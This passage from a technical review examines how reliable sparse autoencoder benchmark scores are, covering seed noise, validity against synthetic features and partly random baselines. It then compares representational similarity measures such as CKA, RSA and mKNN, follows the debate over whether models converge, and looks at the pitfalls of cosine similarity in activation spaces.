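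Whether a bigger dictionary is better also depends on the score. As Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests. One was sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs is noise.

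If a score has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Chanin multiplied this by 2.78, the 95% cut-off when *s* is estimated from five runs, so a difference has to exceed about 3.93*s* to count as reliable.

| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
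| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

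At the standard setting of 10 removed latents, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The formula gives a smallest reliable difference of about 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

Averaging several runs per autoencoder lowers the threshold to about 2.3*s* with three runs and 1.5*s* with five, by Chanin's formula. (The paper's text gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which don't follow from the formula.) The standard deviation varies by up to a factor of two between autoencoders, so the table is only a rough guide.

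A researcher can use these thresholds to tell whether one trained autoencoder scores higher than another, but also has to train each design more than once to tell whether one design is better. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step sampled.

For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. These scores were SCR with 5, 10 or 50 latents removed, TPP with 10, 20 or 100, sparse probing with one latent, sae-probes with 16, and RAVEL's score for the intended change. If winners were random, all three would differ 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores, so the nine cases don't prove that these scores are useless. But a researcher who trained each version once would have reported a winner without knowing that another seed would change it.

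On another nine scores, the same version came first every time, compared with about two scores expected by chance. Squared error ranked the four versions in the same order for all three seeds, with the one-dictionary version first. On sae-probes with five latents, the two-dictionary version always came first. That score was also one of only seven for which differences between versions accounted for more than a fifth of the variance, which almost never happens by chance. The disagreement between squared error and sae-probes looks real, because it persisted after retraining.

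Chanin also measured how well the scores agreed with one another. For four very different autoencoders, the mean rank correlation between scores was 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka versions, it was 0.08, barely higher than for unrelated rankings. The sparse probing scores with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

Most of these scores probably can't rank designs as similar as the Matryoshka versions. For a typical score, only about a tenth of the variance came from differences between the versions, and each panel had just four autoencoders. Even if two such scores agreed perfectly about the real differences, single measurements with independent noise would have a correlation of only about 0.1. The drop to 0.08 therefore doesn't show that the scores measure different things.

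### Testing the scores against known features

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested whether autoencoders with higher scores had dictionaries closer to the true features. Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, this test used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions. Each of the 35 trained autoencoders had room for only 4,096 of them.

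Sparse probing tracked dictionary quality fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for features and combinations of features that the autoencoders had room for. But the test was too easy, since with 16 latents nearly every autoencoder had an accuracy above 99% on single features, even though their dictionaries varied a lot in quality.

SCR and TPP failed to track dictionary quality reliably. With 10 latents removed, SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with dictionary quality, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its standard setting. For features that the autoencoders had no room for, it was 0.42, when it should have been about zero.

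The two tests also failed the simpler check that scores should improve as an autoencoder trains. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP scores fell during training for all four of the very different autoencoders. SCR scores fell for two of the four even at the test's standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

The evidence against TPP is less clear than the evidence against SCR. When 10 or fewer latents were removed, TPP improved during training for all four autoencoders. On three other versions of the synthetic data, its correlation with dictionary quality was between 0.65 and 0.77, although each comparison had only nine autoencoders, including deliberately broken ones and the perfect one. Small differences in TPP are still too noisy to trust.

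No single autoencoder was best, even when the true features were known. Chanin measured how closely each autoencoder's dictionary matched the true directions and how accurately its latents switched on and off. As autoencoders used more latents, the dictionary match generally held steady or improved, while the latents' accuracy fell for four of the five designs.

Squared error was by far the most precise score in the audit, but as a guide to features it has the same weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common.

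### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual scores distinguish trained autoencoders from partly random ones. They made one version with a fixed random decoder and one with a fixed random encoder. In a third, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

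| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across two language models and two autoencoder designs, explained variance was significantly higher for the trained autoencoder than for the baseline in all 30 comparisons. Sparse probing with one latent separated the two in 21 comparisons, and RAVEL did so in 20. The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization, but Korznikov and colleagues ran this test only once per autoencoder.

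They overstate the result when they conclude that the partly random versions match trained autoencoders. Their summary gives the partly random versions 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 on each for trained autoencoders. But the 0.69 comes from the version with a random decoder, which did much worse on RAVEL, and the 0.73 comes from the version with a decoder near its random start, which did significantly worse on sparse probing. No partly random version in the table matched the trained autoencoder on both. With only three seeds, even a difference that isn't significant may be real.

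The version kept near its random start could also learn quite a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but it can turn noticeably towards one.

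An experiment by Chanin helps explain why some scores failed to detect the random parts. The experiment shuffled the decoder of a trained autoencoder, so that each latent pointed in the wrong direction. Sparse probing stayed at about 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79, because neither test uses the decoder. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR from 0.21 to about zero. An autoencoder with a random decoder can therefore still score well on sparse probing, because its encoder was trained. When the encoder was random, sparse probing was significantly lower in most comparisons.

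Another problem with automated interpretability is its high baseline. In SAEBench's version, the judge sees 14 texts, of which 10 are random and usually don't activate the latent. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore be right about 71% of the time. When Chanin replaced all the weights with random ones, the score was still 0.69, so a score of 0.79 is only 0.10 higher than random weights get.

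Researchers have also trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* states its conclusion in its title. Karvonen and colleagues found a small gap in automated interpretability between a trained and an untrained Pythia model, and large gaps in sparse probing and SCR. TPP was higher for the untrained model, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because the untrained model's probes started from a lower accuracy.

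### Is the disagreement a fault?

Some of the disagreement between scores reflects different uses. A researcher who wants to replace activations with reconstructions, for example to trace a circuit, needs low KL. One who wants a latent to flag a concept doesn't need a good decoder, so it is correct that shuffling the decoder leaves the sparse probing score unchanged. One who wants to edit a model's knowledge needs both the encoder and the decoder to work, which RAVEL tests. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the eight scores into one, because the weights would be arbitrary and would hide these trade-offs.

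*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) similarly argues for using several scores to check whether an autoencoder still works after developers prune the language model. It points out that an autoencoder can have a reconstruction score of 0.99 while 5% of its latents misbehave. It uses absorption to look for broken latents, and SCR and TPP to check that interventions still work. The possibility of misbehaving latents is a good reason to test interventions, but the paper appeared three months after Chanin's audit and still relies on SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed. Chanin didn't test these scores on pruned models, so they may work better there, but small differences would need repeated runs to confirm.

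Researchers are still proposing new scores. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the overall size of the latents matches the size of the original activation. Each new score gives developers another measure on which their autoencoder might rank first, so it needs the same checks for noise and validity as the old ones.

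SCR gives the opposite result when the researcher removes 500 latents instead of 10. Different uses can't justify this, because both versions are supposed to measure how well the autoencoder separates concepts. The reversal matters for Matryoshka because SCR and TPP are two of the five scores on which it led. Its lead on SCR was too large to be noise, but it is weak evidence because the test is doubtful. The main evidence for Matryoshka is its performance on absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, and on RAVEL and sparse probing. Sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range, and with one latent, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable. A researcher worried about absorption still has good reason to choose Matryoshka, while BatchTopK is the better choice for one who mainly needs accurate reconstructions from few latents.

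## Are two networks' representations alike?

An autoencoder's score compares activations with their reconstructions. Comparing two networks is harder because neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other, and one network may have more neurons. Any similarity measure therefore has to ignore some differences, and which ones it ignores can determine the result.

### Six measures and their formulas

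Suppose two networks process the same *n* inputs. Let X be one network's table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the other's. The researcher subtracts the mean from each column. Let ‖X‖² be the sum of the squared entries of X.

**Regression fit** is the share of the variance in Y that the best linear function of X explains:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²,

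where the minimum runs over all matrices W. The result can change when X and Y trade places. If the network has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear function can usually fit anything perfectly, even random numbers. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, therefore test the fit on inputs that they held out.

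**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common score is the mean of these correlations:

CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / *k*.

**Linear CKA** has the formula

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The entries of XᵀY measure how strongly each neuron in one network varies with each neuron in the other. CKA also equals the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries measure how similarly each network represents each pair of inputs.

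**RSA** starts with the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(*d*X(*i*, *j*), *d*Y(*i*, *j*)) over all pairs of inputs.

Researchers use several kinds of distance and correlation here. The examples below use straight-line distance.

**Procrustes distance** is what remains after the best rotation or reflection R, with both tables rescaled to a total size of 1:

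min ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …).

The singular values *s* of XᵀY measure the strength of each pattern that the networks share. *Contravariance Theory* points out that CKA adds up the squares of these values instead, so the strongest shared patterns count for more.

**Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN)** is the average share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common:

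mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |NX(*i*) ∩ NY(*i*)| / *k*,

where NX(*i*) and NY(*i*) are the sets of neighbours of input *i*.

### A perfect regression fit with a low CKA

Suppose four pictures show a big red, a big blue, a small red and a small blue object. Network A has ten identical neurons that output 1 for big and −1 for small, and one neuron that outputs 1 for red and −1 for blue. Network B has one neuron for size and ten for colour.

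| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Regression fit | Any invertible linear change to the network that makes the predictions | 1 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear change to either network | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.20 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | −0.39 |
| RSA, rank correlation | The same, and any increasing change to the distances | 0.50 |
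| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.85 (0 is identical) |
| mKNN, *k* = 1 | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 0 |
| mKNN, *k* = 2 | Any change that keeps each input's two nearest neighbours | 1 |

Both networks contain the same information, so regression and CCA give perfect scores. But distances depend mostly on size in A and on colour in B, so the nearest neighbour of the big red object is the big blue one in A and the small red one in B. With *k* = 1, mKNN therefore has its lowest possible value. With *k* = 2, each network's list contains both of these neighbours, and mKNN has its highest possible value.

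*Contravariance Theory* proves a general version of this. With *M* copies of one feature in A and *M* copies of the other in B, CKA is 2*M*/(*M*² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. The networks can even compute the same function, because each can split a feature's outgoing weight equally among the copies. The paper also proves that a CKA close to 1 does guarantee a good Procrustes match and a good regression fit.

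Whether 0.20 is wrong depends on the use. The regression result is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what a later layer could read out of the activations. But A and B are very different for a researcher who plans to retrieve similar images by distance. The paper treats the copies as redundancy and proposes counting each distinct neuron once, which would raise CKA to 1 here.

It also argues that the choice of measure matters little for networks that solve hard tasks. If two such networks have no spare neurons, and a linear map connects them at two adjacent layers, their individual neurons must match too. Large trained networks may well have spare neurons, though, and the CKA example shows how much such neurons can change the score.

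Two networks can also share features even when a linear map between their activations fits poorly. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows that CKA then depends on how the features overlap in each network, so two networks with identical features can score below 1 if those overlaps differ.

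### Which measures track what a network does?

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in 2019. They trained networks of the same design from different random starts and tested whether each measure matched a layer to the same layer in another network. CKA often identified corresponding representations better than other measures, as *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) notes, and it became a standard choice.

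A measure can tell layers apart without registering changes that affect behaviour. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether measures change when a network's abilities change and stay the same otherwise. They varied the random initialisation and deleted some of the directions along which activations vary, then compared each measure with the change in probe accuracy and in performance on unfamiliar data. CCA and CKA had different weaknesses. Procrustes, a much older method, did surprisingly well, but in some settings every measure failed.

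Davari and colleagues showed that researchers can change CKA substantially while barely changing a network's behaviour. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) cites this as a reason not to treat CKA as evidence that two models do the same thing. CKA is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the activations for 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over 100 dimensions, and a researcher copies them but moves one input's activations extremely far away. CKA between the original and the copy falls to about 0.01. If the activations moved directly away from a classifier's decision boundary, the classifier would still label every input the same way.

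CKA can also stay the same when a network changes. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a penalty that pushed neurons to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed near 98.5%. CKA between specialized and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks, and RSA and Procrustes didn't change significantly either. But the specialized networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%), and their neurons formed more separate pathways for each digit. A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same circuits.

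*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Soni and colleagues that the choice of measure can profoundly change which models seem most brain-like. Recording methods can also affect the result. *Contravariance Theory* gives the example of a brain area with 25 patches, each devoted to an unrelated kind of feature. Recordings from a single patch would have an RSA of only 0.2 with the whole area, but regression from the whole area could still predict them perfectly.

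Wu and colleagues tested how well each measure separates 35 vision models into families by architecture and training method. They scored each measure by dividing the gap between the average similarity within and across families by the standard deviation. RSA scored 3.95 and CKA 3.91. Regression scored lower, as expected, because its flexible linear map can remove many of the differences between families. RSA and CKA are therefore better at identifying a model's family, but not necessarily at showing whether two models encode the same information.

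### Do growing models converge?

These differences became central to a dispute about whether AI models come to represent the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that they do, even when one model learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

Their test used 1,024 images with captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. The researchers then checked whether images that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. More capable language models tended to score higher.

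Gröger and colleagues object that larger models can get higher scores by chance, for two reasons. The first is width. On a finite sample, even unrelated neurons have a small correlation, whose square averages 1/(*n* − 1). CKA's numerator adds up squares over every pair of neurons, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. For unrelated networks with *d*₁ and *d*₂ independent neurons of equal variance, and many more inputs than neurons, this gives

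average CKA ≈ √(*d*₁*d*₂) / (*n* − 1).

With 100 such neurons in each network and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.10. Real neurons are correlated, so the value depends on the effective number of dimensions the activations spread over, which usually grows with width.

The baseline for mKNN doesn't depend on the networks' width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's *k* nearest neighbours in one has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among its *k* nearest neighbours in the other, where *n* is the number of inputs. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, the average score is about 0.01.

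Depth also raises the highest score between two models, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but when Gröger and colleagues built models from pure noise, the highest CKA was still greater for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

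### Calibrating by shuffling

Their correction compares each score with scores for wrongly paired inputs:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Compare all pairs of layers again and record the highest score.
3. Repeat many times and find a threshold *c* that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the real score as (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*), or 0 if it is below the threshold.

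This calibration works for any measure with a maximum of 1. It also accounts for the search over layers, because each shuffled run repeats the whole search. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result would still favour deep models.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to small distances showed no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are or on their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

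A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but still positive. Gröger and colleagues say they found little evidence of global convergence, and they don't claim to have disproved it.

### Neighbours, distances and spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that comparing mKNN results with CKA results changes two things at once. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If mKNN shows convergence and CKA doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

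They therefore wanted a global measure that doesn't use the lengths of distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs without loops, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

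They then required shared links to have similar lengths too, giving each link a weight of

exp(−|ln(length in X / length in Y)| / *t*),

with lengths first rescaled within each model. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at *t* = 1, 0.39 at *t* = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at *t* = 0.01. At *t* = 0.1, the calibrated scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. The trend with model size also flattened as *t* fell. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

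The flatter trend is better evidence of this than the lower scores, since a stricter rule has to lower the scores whether or not this is true. But at very small values of *t*, only links that happen to match almost exactly still count, so noise could also flatten the trend.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found a bigger problem with the trees. When no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore measures mostly the same thing as mKNN with *k* = 1, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between their tree scores and mKNN. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs.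 But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size, so the trees are weak evidence for global convergence.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. When a researcher shuffles the captions, the highest CKA usually comes from the layers with the most effective dimensions. The best real match may be between other layers, where chance scores are much lower. In that case, the calibration corrects the match by subtracting a threshold that comes from different layers.

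Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the smaller model now ranks higher. This can happen even if very little of the similarity in the larger model's best layers is due to chance.

Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

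| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With ordinary CKA, the trend remained after calibration only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. mKNN and a version of CKA with a chance baseline of zero showed nearly the same trend before and after calibration in every family. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair of layers, the trend in ordinary CKA kept its sign after calibration in all four families.

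This is a good reason to doubt that calibration disproved global convergence, but it doesn't establish convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. The shuffling test is still valid for checking whether two models agree more than expected by chance, but it is less suitable for comparing how much two pairs of models agree.

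The trend also depends on how researchers prepare the activations before comparing them. Shi and colleagues followed Huh and colleagues in clipping extreme activation values before rescaling each vector to the same length. With clipping, the trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This is only one model family at one depth, but the trend reversed for mKNN as well as CKA, so even the better-supported claim about neighbours needs checking under other ways of preparing the data.

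### How many neighbours, out of how many inputs?

Agreement on neighbours also depends on the number of images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to millions of images and found that mKNN fell sharply unless *k* grew with the number of images. With more images to choose from, each model finds a closer match, but the two models no longer pick the same one. In a set of 1,000 images, the nearest neighbours of a dog photo may be photos of other dogs, and a caption is enough to find them. In a set of a million, they may be photos of dogs in the same pose, which the caption doesn't mention. The paper concludes that models share only coarse structure.

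Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change in scale. When they increased the test from 256 images to 16,384 and kept *k* at 10, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance agreement fell proportionally more, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. When *k* was a fixed share of the number of images, mKNN stayed nearly stable for large enough *k*.

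Agreement therefore appears to collapse if the researcher reports the raw score, and to strengthen if the researcher reports its ratio to chance. In absolute terms agreement is low, since a score of 0.0085 with *k* = 10 means that the models share one neighbour for about every 12 images.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether CKA might be low only because one model stretches large distances more than another, even though both rank the distances in the same order. They fitted the best increasing curve between the two models' squared distances. This curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did, so the models differ in which inputs they place farther apart.

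The evidence so far indicates that different networks agree well above chance on which inputs are neighbours, and that this agreement tends to grow with model size under the usual preprocessing. It is still an open question whether the overall arrangement of inputs also converges.

### Nearly equal outputs with different representations

Comparing two models' outputs instead doesn't avoid these problems. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between models' predictions doesn't guarantee similar representations.

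Many language models and image classifiers compute each logit as the dot product of two vectors, one for the input and one for the possible answer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map connects their representations. This is an argument for using regression or CCA rather than CKA to test whether two models are equivalent, because a linear change that the last layer undoes doesn't affect the outputs.

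The guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. For example, a classifier might have two-dimensional representations and four labels. In model A, the label vectors for cat, dog, car and truck point east, north, west and south. In model B, the dog and car vectors are swapped. In both models, the label vectors all have length *L*, and each input's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector for its correct label.

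For a cat picture, both models give "cat" a logit of *L*. Model A gives "dog" 0 and "car" −*L*, while model B gives them the reverse. The average KL divergence between the models is

*L*(1 − e^(−*L*)) / (e^*L* + 2 + e^(−*L*)).

The KL divergence between the two models is 0.12 at *L* = 1 but only 0.0005 at *L* = 10, because both models then give the right label a probability of 99.99%. The input vectors are the same at both values of *L*. No linear map can turn A's input vectors into B's, since cat and car are opposites in A but at right angles in B, and the best linear map explains only half of the variance. Nielsen and colleagues show that KL can be brought as close to zero as desired by increasing *L*.

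KL misses the difference between the models because the difference is in improbable answers. At *L* = 10, model A gives "dog" 22,000 times the probability that model B does for a cat picture, but both probabilities are tiny. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a distance based on the variance of log-probabilities across inputs and answers, which is sensitive to such differences. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 8,192ε, so it is of little use unless the models are extremely close.

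The problem also occurs in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Some classifiers performed about equally well but had very different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer together under the new distance and had more similar representations, which fits the idea that larger models converge.

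KL limits how much two networks' representations can differ if no probability is too small. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a bound on this difference proportional to the square root of KL, multiplied by |ln *p*|/√*p*, where *p* is the lowest probability that the models give any answer. If *p* is one in a million, that factor is about 14,000. Language models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, so even a very low KL guarantees almost nothing about how similar their representations are.

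## What does the cosine similarity of two activation vectors show?

Researchers often describe what they find inside a model as a direction. A probe's weights form a direction, and so does each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. So does a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To check whether two directions stand for the same concept, or how much an activation changes between layers, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity:

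cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### How large is a cosine by chance?

Suppose *u* points along the first axis and *v* is a random vector of length 1. Their cosine is the first coordinate of *v*. The squares of *v*'s *d* coordinates add to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 at 4,096 dimensions.

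By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 between two such vectors is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It is still a weak relationship, because only 1% of one vector's squared length (the squared cosine) lies along the other.

The baseline is higher when a researcher searches many directions for the closest match. The closest of 65,000 random directions to a given autoencoder feature would have a cosine of about 0.07. The baseline is higher still for consecutive layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If a layer adds a vector 30% as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the cosine between the stream before and after is still 0.96.

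The formula also assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations usually share a large common component and vary much more in some directions than in others. Subtracting the mean removes the common component but leaves the variance uneven. If the remaining variance is spread over effectively 100 dimensions, the cosines of unrelated activations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, even if each vector has 4,096 entries.

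### When one coordinate dominates

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate, their cosine is 0. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) have a cosine of about 0.98, although they point in opposite directions without the first coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates in four language models: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could measure how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine of 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, the average was 0.89, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, the average was 0.98, and one coordinate accounted for 99.6%.

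In the later layers, large coordinates affected which pairs of vectors looked most alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. A large coordinate that hardly varied would have raised every cosine but left the other coordinates to determine which pairs looked most alike.

They also set each coordinate to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, so a coordinate that dominates cosine similarity can still matter to the model.

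They standardised the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. Earlier researchers had found that cosines in the last layers barely correlated with human ratings, so the models seemed to have lost information about word meaning by then. Standardising overturned that conclusion, because the last layers then did about as well as the middle ones, or better.

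Subtracting the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their dominant coordinates also had very high variance. Standardising also has a drawback, since it gives a coordinate that is mostly noise as much weight as any other.

### Changing the measure instead of the vectors

A researcher can also keep the vectors unchanged and use Spearman's correlation to compare the order of their entries. A huge coordinate then counts only as the highest rank. For (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), Spearman's correlation is 0.5.

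*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when this helps. The study compared 19 measures on 19 text encoders, which turn sentences into vectors, using seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. The table shows how well the measures' scores correlated with the labels.

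| Encoders | Cosine | Gain from the best other measure | Cosine after removing the ten directions with the most variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 well-spread | 0.602 | 0.001 | 0.588 |
| 9 crowded | 0.324 | 0.055 | 0.417 |

The rank-based measure alone gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders, so the gain doesn't come from picking the best of many alternatives. The gain was largest for GPT-2, where a single coordinate held 41% of the variance and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Across all 19 encoders, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate.

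Most of the well-spread encoders had been trained to make cosine meaningful. But the gain depended on the spread rather than the training in both E5-Mistral, which was crowded despite that training, and multilingual BERT, which was well spread without it.

Removing the ten directions with the most variance cut the other measures' advantage over cosine on crowded encoders by 87%, while removing ten random directions cut it by 10%. Removing the high-variance directions also improved cosine more than switching measures did. It slightly hurt results on the well-spread encoders, because those directions held useful information. Parupudi tested embeddings of short, mostly English texts, so the results may not carry over to single-token activations or steering vectors.

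Cosine ignores the length of the vectors, which can also be informative. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a score that uses how far a model's activations move between tokens and layers to predict whether its answer is correct. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine made the score much worse on Qwen3 reasoning models, and often worse than chance for movement between tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine was sometimes as good or better.

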